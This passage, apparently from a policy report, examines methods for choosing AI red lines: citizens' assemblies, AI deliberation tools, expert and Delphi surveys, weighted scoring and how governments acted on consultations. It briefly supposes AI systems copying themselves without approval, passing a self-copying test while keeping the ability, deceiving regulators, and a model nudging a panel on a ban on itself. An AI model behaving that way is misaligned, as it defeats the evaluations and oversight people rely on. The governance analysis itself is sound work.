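For an international red line, organizers must also decide whose citizens should deliberate. Advocates of citizens' assemblies have proposed a citizens' track for international talks on AI, in which people drawn by lottery from many countries would advise the diplomats. A group of 100 chosen in proportion to world population would have about 17 members from China, 18 from India and four from the United States. A random draw of 100 people from the whole world would include no one from Britain more than 40% of the time. Governments might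 object to these numbers, but equal numbers per country would give a citizen of Malta thousands of times the influence of a citizen of India.

National panels that work from the same materials avoid this problem. Stanford recruited its 2024 samples separately and treats the forum as five independent deliberations. This design can show whether people in each country accept a limit, but not whether they could agree on a text with people from a rival country. A small mixed assembly could then try to agree on a text, starting with the bans every national panel accepted.

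People would probably find it harder to agree on enforcement than on the bans themselves. The Collective Intelligence Project found that people in Asia tended to trust AI companies more than government institutions, while Europeans tended to trust public institutions more. The same ban might therefore need different inspectors in different places to win public confidence.

### AI tools for deliberation

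Software already runs some of these events. Stanford's online platform moderates many small groups at once, using a shared agenda, and lets participants draft and rank questions for the experts. This makes it practical for hundreds of people to deliberate without dozens of trained facilitators.

AI systems can also help people prepare before they meet. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants reflected on a policy question with an AI system before a group discussion. The overall direction of their opinion change did not differ from that in the two comparison conditions, so the system did not seem to push people to one side. Discussion brought the most extreme members of each group closer together in all three conditions, but most strongly after AI-guided reflection. This may help a jury finish its report, though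 organisers should make sure that minority objections are not lost.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) tested whether conversations with language models influence people in the same way as deliberation does. It compared the models' effects in a randomised experiment with shifts of opinion in four large American deliberative polls. The effects and shifts were correlated across many proposals, which is reassuring about the models' influence in general. But a model could still push people the wrong way on one proposal, which for a panel on red lines might be a ban on the model itself.

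Language models can also help with drafting. Konya and colleagues used GPT-4 to turn points of agreement among participants into policy clauses, which experts and members of the public then revised before a final vote. They tested the process on rules for how a chatbot should handle medical advice, vaccine information and wars. The public vote is an important safeguard because the model could turn a red line into a recommendation just by writing "should avoid" instead of "must not".

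So far, AI systems have not proved able to replace the participants. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tried to reproduce a 2017 deliberative poll in South Korea on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. For each language model, the researchers built 498 simulated citizens from the records of real respondents. The simulated citizens reproduced neither the real panel's initial opinions nor how those opinions changed. Their opinions were not consistently closer to the panel's when they debated than when they reasoned alone. Organisers could still use simulated jurors to find confusing passages in a briefing before real jurors read it.

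## Surveying experts

A citizens' jury can decide that AI systems must not copy themselves without approval, but its members can't easily judge whether an inspector would notice if one did. Experts can say whether anyone can measure a breach, whether outsiders could verify it without relying on the company's word, and how a developer might evade the rule.

The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations of training compute, the computing power used to train a model, to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. Such a threshold is easy to measure, and outsiders can check it. But in a consultation that Schuett and colleagues ran, 14 of the 45 participants warned that it can quickly become outdated, partly because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less computing power. A dangerous model could therefore stay below the threshold.

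Expertise doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable, because that is a question of values, and experts seem to agree. The experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed were asked whether limits on risk should follow expert opinion, and their average support was only 0.63 on a scale from −2 to 2.

### One round of agreement ratings

In the simplest kind of expert survey, each person answers once:

1. The organisers write statements, define the key terms and ask outsiders to look for loaded or ambiguous wording.
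2. They invite people from a list drawn up in advance.
3. Respondents rate each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), or say they don't know.
4. The organisers average the ratings and publish how many people gave each answer.

Without the last step, readers can't tell whether an average hides a split, which was also a problem with the poll of 44 organisations.

### The thresholds study

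Schuett and colleagues used this method from mid-September to mid-October 2024 to ask about thresholds, meaning preset points at which an AI company must do more to reduce risk. They invited 379 people, 268 from OECD.AI's expert network and 111 AI researchers from outside it. After three deadline extensions, 166 (44%) had taken part. Participants could skip any of the 98 statements. About 160 people rated the first few, but only about 115 (30% of those invited) rated the last ones.

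Red lines, in the strict sense of capabilities that no safeguard makes acceptable, were one of several kinds of threshold in the survey.

| Statement about red lines | Average |
|---|---|
| If a model crosses one, the company should tell its board of directors | 1.38 |
| If a model crosses one, the company should tell an independent public body | 1.35 |
| If a model crosses one, the company should pause development and deployment until it no longer does | 1.27 |
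| If a model crosses one, the company should tell the government | 1.26 |
| Red lines should determine whether to roll back or shut down a deployed system | 1.07 |
| Some thresholds should be red lines | 1.01 |
| Different capabilities should have different red lines | 0.97 |
| Red lines should determine whether to pause development | 0.93 |

The two statements about pausing scored 1.27 and 0.93, so a campaigner and a company could each accurately quote the score that suited them. The lower-scoring statement came earlier, when about 138 people were still answering. If those who stayed would have averaged 1.27 on it too, the roughly 23 who left must have averaged about −0.8, which seems too low for a group that otherwise mostly agreed. The wording probably explains much of the gap. To "determine whether" to pause sounds like one step in a decision, while the other statement says what a company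 should do.

Some of the support for pausing also follows from the definition, since people who accept that no safeguard is enough have little reason to let development continue. It is more informative to compare this support with the score for pausing when a company exceeds a capability threshold and cannot put adequate safeguards in place, which was only 0.83. Respondents therefore seem to take red lines more seriously than ordinary thresholds, even when adequate safeguards are missing.

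The survey had no question about which capabilities should be red lines, so it provides no evidence on which to set first. It is more useful on enforcement, although the next results cover all kinds of thresholds.

| Task | Average agreement with each answer |
|---|---|
| Verify whether a system exceeds a threshold | Accredited third parties 1.28; state bodies 0.89; AI companies 0.79; third-party auditors, accredited or not 0.46 |
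| Set the thresholds | Panels of stakeholders 1.08; governments and AI companies together −0.03; governments alone −0.42; AI companies alone −1.43 |
| Give input | Academic and research institutions 1.43; civil society 1.28; intergovernmental organisations 1.19; AI companies 1.12; people most affected 1.04; the public 0.66 |

The statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds scored 1.56, the highest of the 98 statements. Respondents also cared who the outsiders were. Support fell from 1.28 to 0.46 when the statement allowed unaccredited auditors.

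The ranking of the groups giving input is less certain. Even in a random sample of 125 people, each average could have a margin of error of up to 0.17, so the gap between AI companies and the people most affected could easily be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the public's lower score. Academia was also the largest sector among respondents, at 26%, which may have helped academic institutions rank first.

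### Did the survey assume its answer?

Schuett and colleagues admit that they never asked participants whether thresholds are appropriate at all, which may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Sceptics could disagree with each statement or add comments, but four participants complained that the fixed answers restricted people who rejected the survey's assumptions.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers, having invited 182 people. They asked an open question about red lines for AI that does AI research, and asked whether measures against the risks of such AI could do more harm than good. The researchers were split on red lines. One at a leading AI company said it would be "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were complying. Others feared that enforcement would take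 unjustifiable surveillance. Several sceptics preferred mandatory reporting, which would let governments see what companies are doing without fixing a limit in advance.

The two results aren't directly comparable because the interviews covered one kind of danger, involved few people and used a looser definition, in which a red line is any limit that should trigger a big response. Still, an average of 1.01 for having red lines is weaker evidence of support than it looks if nobody offered respondents an alternative such as reporting, so an expert survey should also ask sceptics what they would do instead.

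### A public consultation that reached specialists

Alongside the survey, Schuett and colleagues ran a public consultation from 26 July to 1 October 2024, with six open questions on the OECD.AI website. They announced it in a blog post and promoted it by email and on LinkedIn. Two analysts coded the comments independently and then resolved their disagreements.

Fifteen of the 45 participants wanted continuous monitoring and testing of systems that exceed a threshold, 13 wanted rules on accountability and liability, and five wanted outside evaluation through licensing or certification. Three named self-replication as a red line. The questions were open-ended, so these numbers count only the people who mentioned each idea. Many others might have agreed with it.

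Anyone could take part in the consultation, but many who did were specialists. At least four people, including Yoshua Bengio, appear in the published lists for both the survey and the consultation. Schuett had co-written the publication that participants recommended most often, and the runners-up included work by two participants. The consultation therefore added arguments to the survey, but it can't represent the views of the general public.

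### How a Delphi survey works

In a one-off survey, experts can't learn from one another. A Delphi survey lets them do so without meeting:

1. Experts rate the statements anonymously and give their reasons.
2. The organisers summarise the ratings and reasons and send them to everyone.
3. Each expert keeps or revises their answers.
4. The organisers repeat these steps until they reach a stopping point.

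Anonymity makes it easier for a doctoral student to contradict a Nobel laureate. Feedback also clears up disagreements that arise only because people understood a term differently, which is likely with a term like "self-improvement".

Organisers can stop after a fixed number of rounds, when enough people agree, or when answers stop changing. A fixed number limits the cost and helps keep busy people from dropping out. Stopping at agreement is riskier, because the survey continues until the minority gives in. If organisers stop when answers are stable, they can report a lasting disagreement as a result. They should publish their stopping rule before the first round, because otherwise they could stop when they like the answer.

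Feedback can also pull people towards the middle of the group. Suppose ten experts rate from 1 to 5 how easily a regulator could detect unapproved self-copying. Five say 1 and five say 5, so the median is 3. After seeing the median, everyone moves one point towards it, which leaves five 2s and five 4s. If consensus means that 90% of ratings are within one point of the median, the panel has now reached consensus, although nobody chose 3. Readers can detect this only if the organisers publish the ratings from every round and the experts' reasons for changing them.

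### A Delphi survey of AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used that definition of consensus in a three-round Delphi survey of 272 experts in late 2025. The survey covered 24 risks, and experts estimated the severity only of risks in their own field.

Experts rated five risks as the most severe if governments and companies carry on as they are: dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, and false information. Their average ratings ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, so their order is almost meaningless.

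A second question, which asked all the experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most, gave different results. The top risk, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by only 27% of experts. Overreliance on AI came eighth, but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may find risks outside their field more striking, or care about things that the severity scale leaves out. Organisers who want a ranking from experts have to decide whether everyone ranks every risk or specialists rate only the risks they know.

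Experts agreed most often on the highest ratings of how vulnerable different groups are to each risk. They reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of 5, but on only 14% of those with a median of 3. The definition of consensus should have produced the opposite pattern, because it counts answers from 2 to 4 as agreement when the median is 3, but only 4 and 5 when the median is 5. So the panel's agreement about who is most exposed doesn't look like an artefact of the definition.

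Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. Saeri and colleagues write that such a chance would be "intolerable" under many risk management frameworks. Calling a risk intolerable is a value judgement, though, and the experts estimated only probabilities. The definition of a catastrophe also covers both a million deaths and a financial loss of $100 billion, and many people would accept a 10% chance of the financial loss but not of the deaths.

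*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) already compares these results with the risks that US federal documents cover, to look for gaps. But a severe risk doesn't always suggest a red line. "Centralisation of power", for example, doesn't name an act that a law could forbid, so someone would first have to work out which step towards it to ban.

### Asking what is desirable and what is likely

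Some Delphi surveys, known as Policy Delphis, look for disagreement on purpose. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports one on how Europe should govern AI. The organisers invited 203 experts in 2024. Of these, 22 answered the first round, 19 answered the second, and only 12 answered both. The organisers let new people join the second round and sent back only general findings, so the survey can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

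The survey asked separately whether each policy was desirable and whether it was likely, which is its most useful feature. 86% of respondents wanted robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade, through treaties or international bodies, but only about a quarter thought it likely. Nearly half wanted severe restrictions on ever larger models for safety reasons, and 9% expected them within a few years. If a survey asks only whether experts "support" a red line, some may rate it low because they think it won't happen, and readers will mistake this for opposition.

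The survey also used a generous measure of consensus. Ojanen and colleagues added up neighbouring answers and counted any total above 80% as high consensus. On whether restrictions were likely, 41% of respondents were neutral and 41% said "unlikely", so the result was labelled high consensus. With 22 respondents, one different answer could have lowered the label to medium.

The organisers dropped ranking questions after the first round because experts found some of them difficult and considered many of the options equally important. Even experts may therefore struggle to rank red lines, so best-worst scaling would probably suit them better too.

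### The same questions for researchers and the public

The best comparison of experts with the public is about whether AI systems could have experiences such as pleasure and pain, rather than about red lines. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults the same questions in May 2024.

The two groups made similar forecasts. When asked for the year by which such systems would be 50% likely to exist, both gave a median of 2050. But they disagreed about policy:

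| Statement | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should never choose to build such systems | 41% agree, 31% disagree | 17% agree, 59% disagree |
| Governments should ban them | 31% agree, 41% disagree | 66% disagree |
| Governments should regulate now | 66% agree | 41% agree, 40% disagree |
| Developers should adopt safeguards now | 85% agree | 68% agree |

Because the survey asked about forecasts as well as policy, it could rule out one explanation for the public's greater caution, that the public expected such systems sooner. The public gave a higher probability than researchers did that they would never exist. It was more inclined to think they would be especially dangerous to humanity (59% against 46%), which may explain some of the gap. Another possible explanation is that researchers would bear much of the burden of a ban on their own work. The survey can't distinguish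 between these two explanations.

Organisers of a red lines survey could use this design to ask experts and the public how likely AI systems are to copy themselves without approval, how bad that would be, and whether the law should forbid it. If the groups agree on the first two questions but not the third, more technical briefing is unlikely to resolve the disagreement.

### Who counts as an expert

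The researchers in that survey qualified by publishing at leading AI conferences, which shows that they know how to build AI systems but not that they know much about consciousness. Most respondents in both groups also considered the expertise of neuroscientists and psychologists very important for deciding whether a system has experiences.

Red lines need a similar mix of expertise. A virologist can judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a weapon, and a former arms inspector may know more than a virologist or a programmer about catching a country that cheats. The outside researchers invited to the thresholds study had a median of 2,250 citations, which is a reasonable sign of scientific standing but a weak sign of such practical knowledge. It is better to choose experts separately for each question, or to let them skip what they don't know, as Saeri and colleagues did when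 asking about severity.

Recruitment narrows the group further. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) recruited experts through a conference and the researchers' own contacts, and reached too few people from industry. In *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026), 91% of the 54 respondents were based in Europe or North America, and people who were already worried may have been more likely to reply. In the thresholds study, 61% of respondents lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or France. None of these samples could show whether Chinese specialists would trust a particular way of verifying a treaty.

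### Conflicts of interest and results by sector

The experts in the thresholds study gave their second-highest score, 1.54, to the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set. Such conflicts can also influence the survey itself. Respondents who agreed to be named include employees of Google, Microsoft and IBM, and two people from CeSIA, which later launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They may all have answered sincerely, but companies could lose money from some limits, and campaigners have a cause to advance.

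Saeri and colleagues note that some of their panellists may have commercial or policy interests, and argue that anonymous answers and aggregate reporting limit the effect. Anonymity protects panellists who disagree with their employer, but aggregate reporting prevents readers from seeing whether one sector lowered the average.

Schuett and colleagues did compare sectors, and reported five large gaps.

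| Statement | Private sector | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Use training compute to identify systems that need further scrutiny | −0.17 | 0.79 |
| Have separate thresholds for open models, whose weights are broadly available | −0.42 | 0.52 |
| If a model exceeds a capability threshold, tell an independent public body | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| The limits of current evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set | 0.67 | 1.45 |
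| Derive capability thresholds from limits on risk | −0.08 | 0.70 |

None of these statements is about red lines, so the gaps don't show that industry opposes red lines. The groups also seem to have been small. Schuett and colleagues don't give their sizes, but every private-sector average is a multiple of 1/12 and every average for the other respondents is a multiple of 1/33, which suggests 12 people from the private sector and 33 others, or possibly twice as many. The gaps are too large to be mostly chance, but a dozen people are too few to represent an industry.

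The mix of respondents can still change the overall result. Across all respondents, using training compute to choose systems for scrutiny scored 0.68, which is moderate support. If half the respondents had come from the private sector and each group had kept its average, the score would have been about 0.31, close to neutral. Organisers should therefore publish each sector's average score and number of respondents, and ask respondents to declare their employer, funding and any campaign they belong to.

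The gap on evaluations shows why organisers can't simply exclude people with a stake in the outcome. Company staff may worry less about the limits of testing because they know the tests better, or because they want regulators to accept them. Organisers can't tell which from an average of the responses. They could instead ask company staff to describe how a model might pass a test for self-copying and still be able to copy itself, and then have independent auditors try it.

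## Combining the answers into a shortlist

A poll may show that most people want a ban that experts think nobody could verify. Organisers then have to decide whether to shortlist it. The decision is easier if they used each method for a question it suited, and ran the methods in an order that let early results improve later ones.

### Which method to use, and when

| Question | Method that can answer it | What it leaves open |
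|---|---|---|
| How widely do people support the limit? | Poll, with a briefed group | Whether the limit would work |
| Which limits do people put first? | Best-worst scaling in the same poll | Whether they want any of them |
| Why do people want or reject it? | Citizens' jury or assembly | How common each reason is |
| What wording works? | Open consultation to find loopholes, then cognitive interviews | How many people support the result |
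| Could anyone verify a breach? | Survey of experts chosen for that question | How much risk is acceptable |
| What would people give up for stricter enforcement? | Conjoint experiment | Whether stricter enforcement would catch more breaches |

None of these methods shows whether a rival government would sign an agreement. For that, organisers have to talk to officials and diplomats.

A sensible order is:

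1. **Open consultation.** Outsiders point out loopholes and missing options while the list is still easy to change.
2. **First expert round.** Specialists repair definitions and say how an inspector might detect a breach. They can attach a warning to an option but shouldn't delete it, because the public would then never see it.
3. **Citizens' jury.** Jurors work out the best arguments on each side and check that the new wording still says what people mean.
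4. **Poll.** This comes late because later changes to the wording would leave the organisers with percentages for a ban that nobody is proposing any more.
5. **Second expert round.** Specialists rate the final wording, which the jury may have made easier or harder to verify.

This order is based on common sense rather than research. All five steps could easily take most of a year, since the EU's consultation on prohibited practices ran for four weeks and the Swiss assembly's report took about three months to appear. Organisers with only two months could keep the poll and one expert round and replace the jury with a dozen cognitive interviews, but they would learn much less about people's reasons.

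### Adding up scores

Multi-criteria analysis is a way to compare options that have different strengths. Analysts choose criteria and give each one a weight. They score each option on every criterion, multiply each score by the criterion's weight, and add up the results for each option. They then run a sensitivity test, changing the weights and scores to see whether the ranking changes. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a British government guide, recommends the technique for cutting a long list of policies to a short one when simpler comparisons don't settle the matter.

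The scores below are invented. They run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more support, more severe harm from a breach, or easier verification.

| Candidate | Public support | Severity, judged by experts | Verifiability | Total, equal weights | Total, half the weight on verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 9 | 4 | **7.0** | 6.25 |
| Y | 5 | 8 | 7 | 6.7 | **6.75** |
| Z | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5.7 | 5.5 |

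In the last column, support and severity each have a quarter of the weight, so X's total is 0.25 × 8 + 0.25 × 9 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.25.

X wins with equal weights, but Y wins when verifiability has half the weight. If support and severity split the remaining weight equally, Y overtakes X once verifiability has more than 40%. Reasonable people could choose weights on either side of that point, so organisers shouldn't announce a winner. They should report that Z comes last, the only placing that is the same under both sets of weights.

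Z's last place depends on the weights. It would overtake Y if public support had more than about 56% of the weight, and X if verifiability had more than about 71%. Analysts can discard an option regardless of the weights only if another option dominates it by scoring higher on every criterion. Neither X nor Y dominates Z, because Z is easier to verify than X and more popular than Y.

The scores need testing too. If the experts had given X a 5 for verifiability instead of a 4, X and Y would tie at 6.75 in the last column. The British guide contains an accidental example of the same problem. In it, raising one criterion's weight from 50% to 60% puts option C ahead of option A, by 83 points to 82.5. But one of C's scores is 40 in an early table and 80 in later ones. With the 40, C would have 75 points and A would stay first.

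### Choosing the weights

Analysts should set each criterion's weight by asking how much the difference between the worst and best options on that criterion matters, a technique known as swing weighting. The guide warns against asking how important each criterion is in general, using the example of buying a family car. Safety matters a great deal, but if all the cars on offer are about equally safe, it shouldn't have much influence on which one to buy.

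Severity could easily be important but of little help in ranking red lines, because every breach is serious. In the Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues, the five most severe risks differed by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Analysts often rescale each criterion so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 100. If these five risks were the only options, rescaling would stretch that trivial gap to 100 points, and a large weight on severity would then make it decisive in the ranking.

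Organisers should fix the weight of each criterion before anyone knows which bans the weights favour. The people choosing the weights need to see the range of scores on each criterion, but not which ban got which score. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) notes that analysts sometimes set up the whole model, including the weights, before they consider any options, for instance when judging bids for a contract.

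Adding up scores is also valid only if the trade-off between two criteria doesn't depend on a third. The Government Analysis Function's guide says to watch for participants who answer "it depends". For example, someone might give up a lot of public support for better verification if a breach could be catastrophic, but very little otherwise. In that case it is simpler to analyse catastrophic and less severe dangers separately.

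The three bans with the highest totals may not work best together as a shortlist. The public might give the IDAIS red line on deceiving regulators a low score because the harm is indirect, but it may be worth including because the other behaviour red lines depend on it.

### Minimum requirements

In a weighted total, a popular ban can score well even if nobody could tell whether anyone was breaking it. Organisers who find this unacceptable can set a minimum score for how easily violations can be detected, and remove any option that falls below it before calculating the totals.

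In the invented example, a minimum of 5 for verifiability eliminates X, and a minimum of 6 for public support eliminates Y. An organiser who sets both is left with Z, which came last in both weighted rankings. Minimum requirements therefore replace arguments about weights with arguments about where to set the cut-offs, and changing a cut-off by one point can eliminate the leading candidate.

Verifiability is the strongest candidate for a minimum requirement. Many participants at The Future Society's London workshop thought red lines could become purely symbolic without technical means of verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that even a danger as grave as the Cuban Missile Crisis might bring rival states to cooperate only if they can check on one another. But this requirement is demanding. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Sullivan,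 who was President Biden's national security adviser, points out that algorithms are much harder to count than missiles, and that discovering everything an algorithm can do is harder still.

But how much verification a ban needs depends on where it applies. A city's own regulator can investigate social scoring without foreign inspectors. Verification methods can also improve. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify nuclear agreements, which helped arms control advance. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) concludes that research on verifying AI may be one of the safer subjects for rivals to share. A ban that fails the minimum should therefore go on a "not yet" list, with a description of the test that somebody would have to invent.

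### Values for the public, facts for experts?

The Government Analysis Function recommends two strictly separate roles. Subject experts say how each option performs, using evidence where possible, and "should not express preferences in this role". A separate group supplies the preferences, though one person may serve in both roles.

Severity doesn't fit this division because an 8 for severity combines an estimate of what would happen with a judgement of how bad that would be. The Government Analysis Function warns that such direct ratings have limited rigour for this reason. The estimate may also be little more than opinion. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson says there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of a military crisis caused by AI. Sun Chenghao, who takes part in the same US–Chinese dialogue, says in a response published with her article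 that current risk ratings depend largely on experts' subjective judgement. Sisson suggests that governments could instead count the scenarios they can foresee, or start with the systems closest to being ready for use. But some scenarios are unforeseeable, and forecasts of readiness go out of date.

Others object that scientists don't have all the facts. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* summarises a meeting in Geneva in July 2026, where participants in a session on red lines said that red lines must draw on the knowledge of affected communities. They also urged policymakers to use existing records of harm rather than wait for scientific consensus. Their argument is persuasive for a practice such as predictive policing. Someone who has tried to challenge a false match can describe how the appeal went, and that account is evidence rather than a preference. The argument is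 less persuasive for self-improving AI, which may not have harmed anyone yet.

Experts and the public can still divide the work if organisers drop the single severity score. Suppose experts estimate that breaking one ban would kill 1,000 people, and that breaking another would expose the private messages of 50 million. Their training doesn't equip them to judge which is worse. They could instead report deaths, people affected, financial losses and whether the damage is permanent separately, and a jury or a briefed sample of the public could then say how much each of these matters. People with direct experience of a harm should be among the experts. This takes an extra round of questions, but with a single score, the people who score severity also decide, without saying so, how many privacy violations are as bad as one death.

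### Minorities and majority rankings

Suppose facial recognition often misidentifies members of a group that makes up 3% of the population. They all rank a ban on it first out of ten red lines, and everyone else ranks the ban last. The ban's average Borda score is then 0.27 out of a possible 9, so it finishes last even if the software regularly gets innocent people arrested.

*Drawing the Line* (2026), by the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital, offers a way to avoid this result. It argues that red lines create no new obligations, because international law already requires states and companies to respect rights such as privacy and equality. Any restriction of a right must be lawful, necessary and proportionate. The paper lists biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and manipulative systems among the practices to prohibit. On this view, a government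 should not use a poll to decide on these bans, just as it should not use one to decide whether to allow torture.

Rankings and polls seem a poor safeguard for such limits. In the study by Lima and colleagues, most answers about practices that the AI Act bans favoured regulating them rather than banning them.

A democratic reply is that if judges and campaigners alone decide what is "necessary" and "proportionate", people may see the ban as imposed on them and elect a government that repeals it. Human rights law also gives little guidance on whether an AI system may copy itself. And rights can count against a ban, for example when a broad restriction on children's use of AI limits their freedom of expression.

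The rights argument seems correct about whether to forbid something, but it doesn't show which bans to pursue first. Diplomats can't negotiate ten treaties at once, even if human rights law requires all ten. Lawyers could therefore check every candidate before the public ranking. If a practice violates a right that no majority may take away, the ban goes on the shortlist whatever its rank and needs no minimum level of public support. The public ranking then orders the remaining candidates.

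Organisers should decide which rights-based ban is most urgent by asking the people those bans would protect. An ordinary poll of 2,000 people would include only about 60 members of a group that makes up 3% of the population, which gives a margin of error of nearly 13 points. A separate sample of 400 members would reduce the margin to about 5 points.

### Popular limits or feasible ones?

Campaigners who want an international agreement also have to choose between the limits people want most and those rival governments would accept soonest.

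MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want American and Chinese officials to start by comparing how they test for a few technical dangers, such as cyberattacks and help with weapons. Red lines might follow, but only once the two sides trust each other more. They cite two analysts who want more from the talks. Paul Triolo thinks governments could use them to define red lines on subjects such as cyber operations and biosecurity, and Chris McGuire wants agreements that constrain AI development in both countries. Sun also thinks the major powers should agree on which military uses of AI are off limits.

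It is hard to predict which limits will be easy to agree on. In November 2024, Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Few reasonable people would disagree, yet Sullivan says that the statement took more than a year to negotiate and that no agreement with China is easy to reach.

MacCarthy and Schonander add that neither country's restraint depended on the other's, since each had its own reasons to keep humans in charge. This suggests that putting feasible limits first has a weakness, because rivals may agree most readily to ban things they never planned to do. Sullivan thinks the statement was still valuable because it showed that the two countries could manage a risk together while competing.

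A popular limit can be far from feasible, as autonomous weapons show. ITIF's poll and the Maryland survey found that large majorities of Americans want a human to make the final decision to use lethal force and favour a treaty with inspections. But Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* describes a recent setback for a binding treaty. On 24 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking governments to start negotiating one, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

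Days earlier, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had announced a much narrower understanding between President Trump and Xi. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that both sides agreed no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. A single drone strike might not count as major, and a human can be "involved" without making the final decision. Participants in London also warned that outsiders can't easily tell whether an officer weighed a decision or merely approved the software's recommendation. The public therefore supports a different ban from the one the two presidents accepted, and campaigners shouldn't cite the polls as support for the presidents'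 version.

Public support still matters for adopting a red line and keeping it. The London participants expected companies to lobby against red lines and threaten to withdraw their services, and a government is more likely to resist that pressure if voters care about the ban. The participants also considered building coalitions a necessary first step towards governing cross-border risks.

The choice becomes easier if organisers ask whether a ban would work in one country alone. A ban on social scoring protects a country's residents even if no other government adopts it, whereas a ban on self-copying AI does not, because a system released abroad can spread across borders. Governments can put bans that work alone into national law, starting with the most popular. The London participants thought gradual progress of this kind, through procurement rules and model laws that countries adapt, was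 the most practical route. Bans that need rivals' cooperation belong in negotiations, where feasibility has to count for more, especially since neither American nor Chinese respondents showed a preference for international rules over national ones.

AI advice on weapons of mass destruction is a good candidate for the international list, because terrorists with such weapons would threaten every government. Some London participants wanted to extend the existing biological and chemical weapons conventions to AI instead of negotiating a new treaty. Others warned that states may not want to give up AI that could help their own weapons programmes.

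Two rivals can also agree when the wider UN does not. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) argues that the major powers are starting to agree about catastrophic dangers, but Goldberg says that developed and developing countries see sharply different risks. Organisers who score feasibility should therefore say whose agreement they mean.

### When the public and experts disagree

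In the invented example, the public prefers Z to Y by 7 points to 5, while experts rate a breach of Y as more severe than a breach of Z, by 8 to 5. Averaging the scores would hide this disagreement, so organisers should publish both sets and then find out why they differ.

Whoever combines the answers should first check that the public and the experts judged the same wording. If experts read a two-page definition of a red line and the public read one sentence, the two groups may have had different bans in mind. The next step is to ask both groups about the danger and the ban in separate questions, as Dreksler and colleagues did, to find out whether they disagree about facts or values.

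If the public and experts disagree about likelihood or consequences, organisers can show a random half of a new sample the experts' estimates, how much the experts disagree with each other, and the best arguments against the estimates. If 65% of this half would forbid Y, compared with 50% of the other half, then information explains part of the gap between the public and experts, and the 65% figure is the better guide. If the estimates make no difference, people may understand the danger but care more about something else, or they may distrust the experts, so the survey should ask them why.

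When the public and experts disagree about values, the public's priorities should normally decide which red lines come first, subject to the check for minority rights. Experts would still decide how to word each ban and how to test for breaches. If the public wants a ban that experts say nobody can verify, a government could begin by requiring companies to report what their systems do, and pay for research into how to detect breaches.

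The hardest case is a danger that experts consider imminent and irreversible but that the public ranks low. If a government waits for public opinion to change, the harm could happen before a ban is in place. It could instead adopt a temporary ban that expires after a set period, for example two years, unless legislators renew it, and publish the experts' reasons and financial interests alongside it. If the experts are wrong, the public will have gone two years without whatever the ban prohibited.

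## What governments and companies did with the results

A government can thank everyone who answered a consultation, publish a summary and then do what it had planned anyway. Four signs suggest that the answers made a difference:

1. **Commitment.** Before the results came in, the people with the power to decide said what they would do with them.
2. **Reasoned reply.** Afterwards, they explained which requests they accepted or rejected, and why.
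3. **Traceable change.** Outsiders can compare an earlier text with the final one and find the wording that changed.
4. **No simpler explanation.** The change would probably not have happened without the exercise.

Vague commitments have little value because they can be met without acting on the results. A minister who promises only to "consider" a jury's results can keep that promise by reading them. A promise to put the jury's top three bans to a vote in parliament is harder to drop, because the minister would struggle to explain why the vote never took place.

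Ruling out simpler explanations for a decision is hardest, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the consultation. Dates help, since a decision can't result from a consultation that came later. A match between request and decision is also stronger evidence if participants asked for something unusual. If a jury calls for "trustworthy AI" and the next government strategy promises it, the match is very weak evidence that the jury influenced the strategy.

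Results can also influence decisions without leaving these signs. A minister might see a poll and quietly drop a plan to repeal a ban, and no text would change.

### EU guidelines written in eight weeks

The European AI Office's consultation on prohibited practices closed on 11 December 2024. The Commission published its guidelines on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect. The Brussels think tank CEPS analysed the replies, but its analysis did not appear until May.

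This order of events doesn't show that officials ignored the replies, though it looks bad. The officials had all 383, and a small team could read that many in eight weeks, even over Christmas. The delay mainly hurt outsiders, who could not compare the guidelines with the replies when the guidelines came out.

The consultation weakly meets the test of commitment, since its stated purpose was to inform the guidelines. It does worse on giving a reasoned reply, because CEPS was tasked with summarising the responses, and a summary does not explain why the Commission accepted one argument and rejected another.

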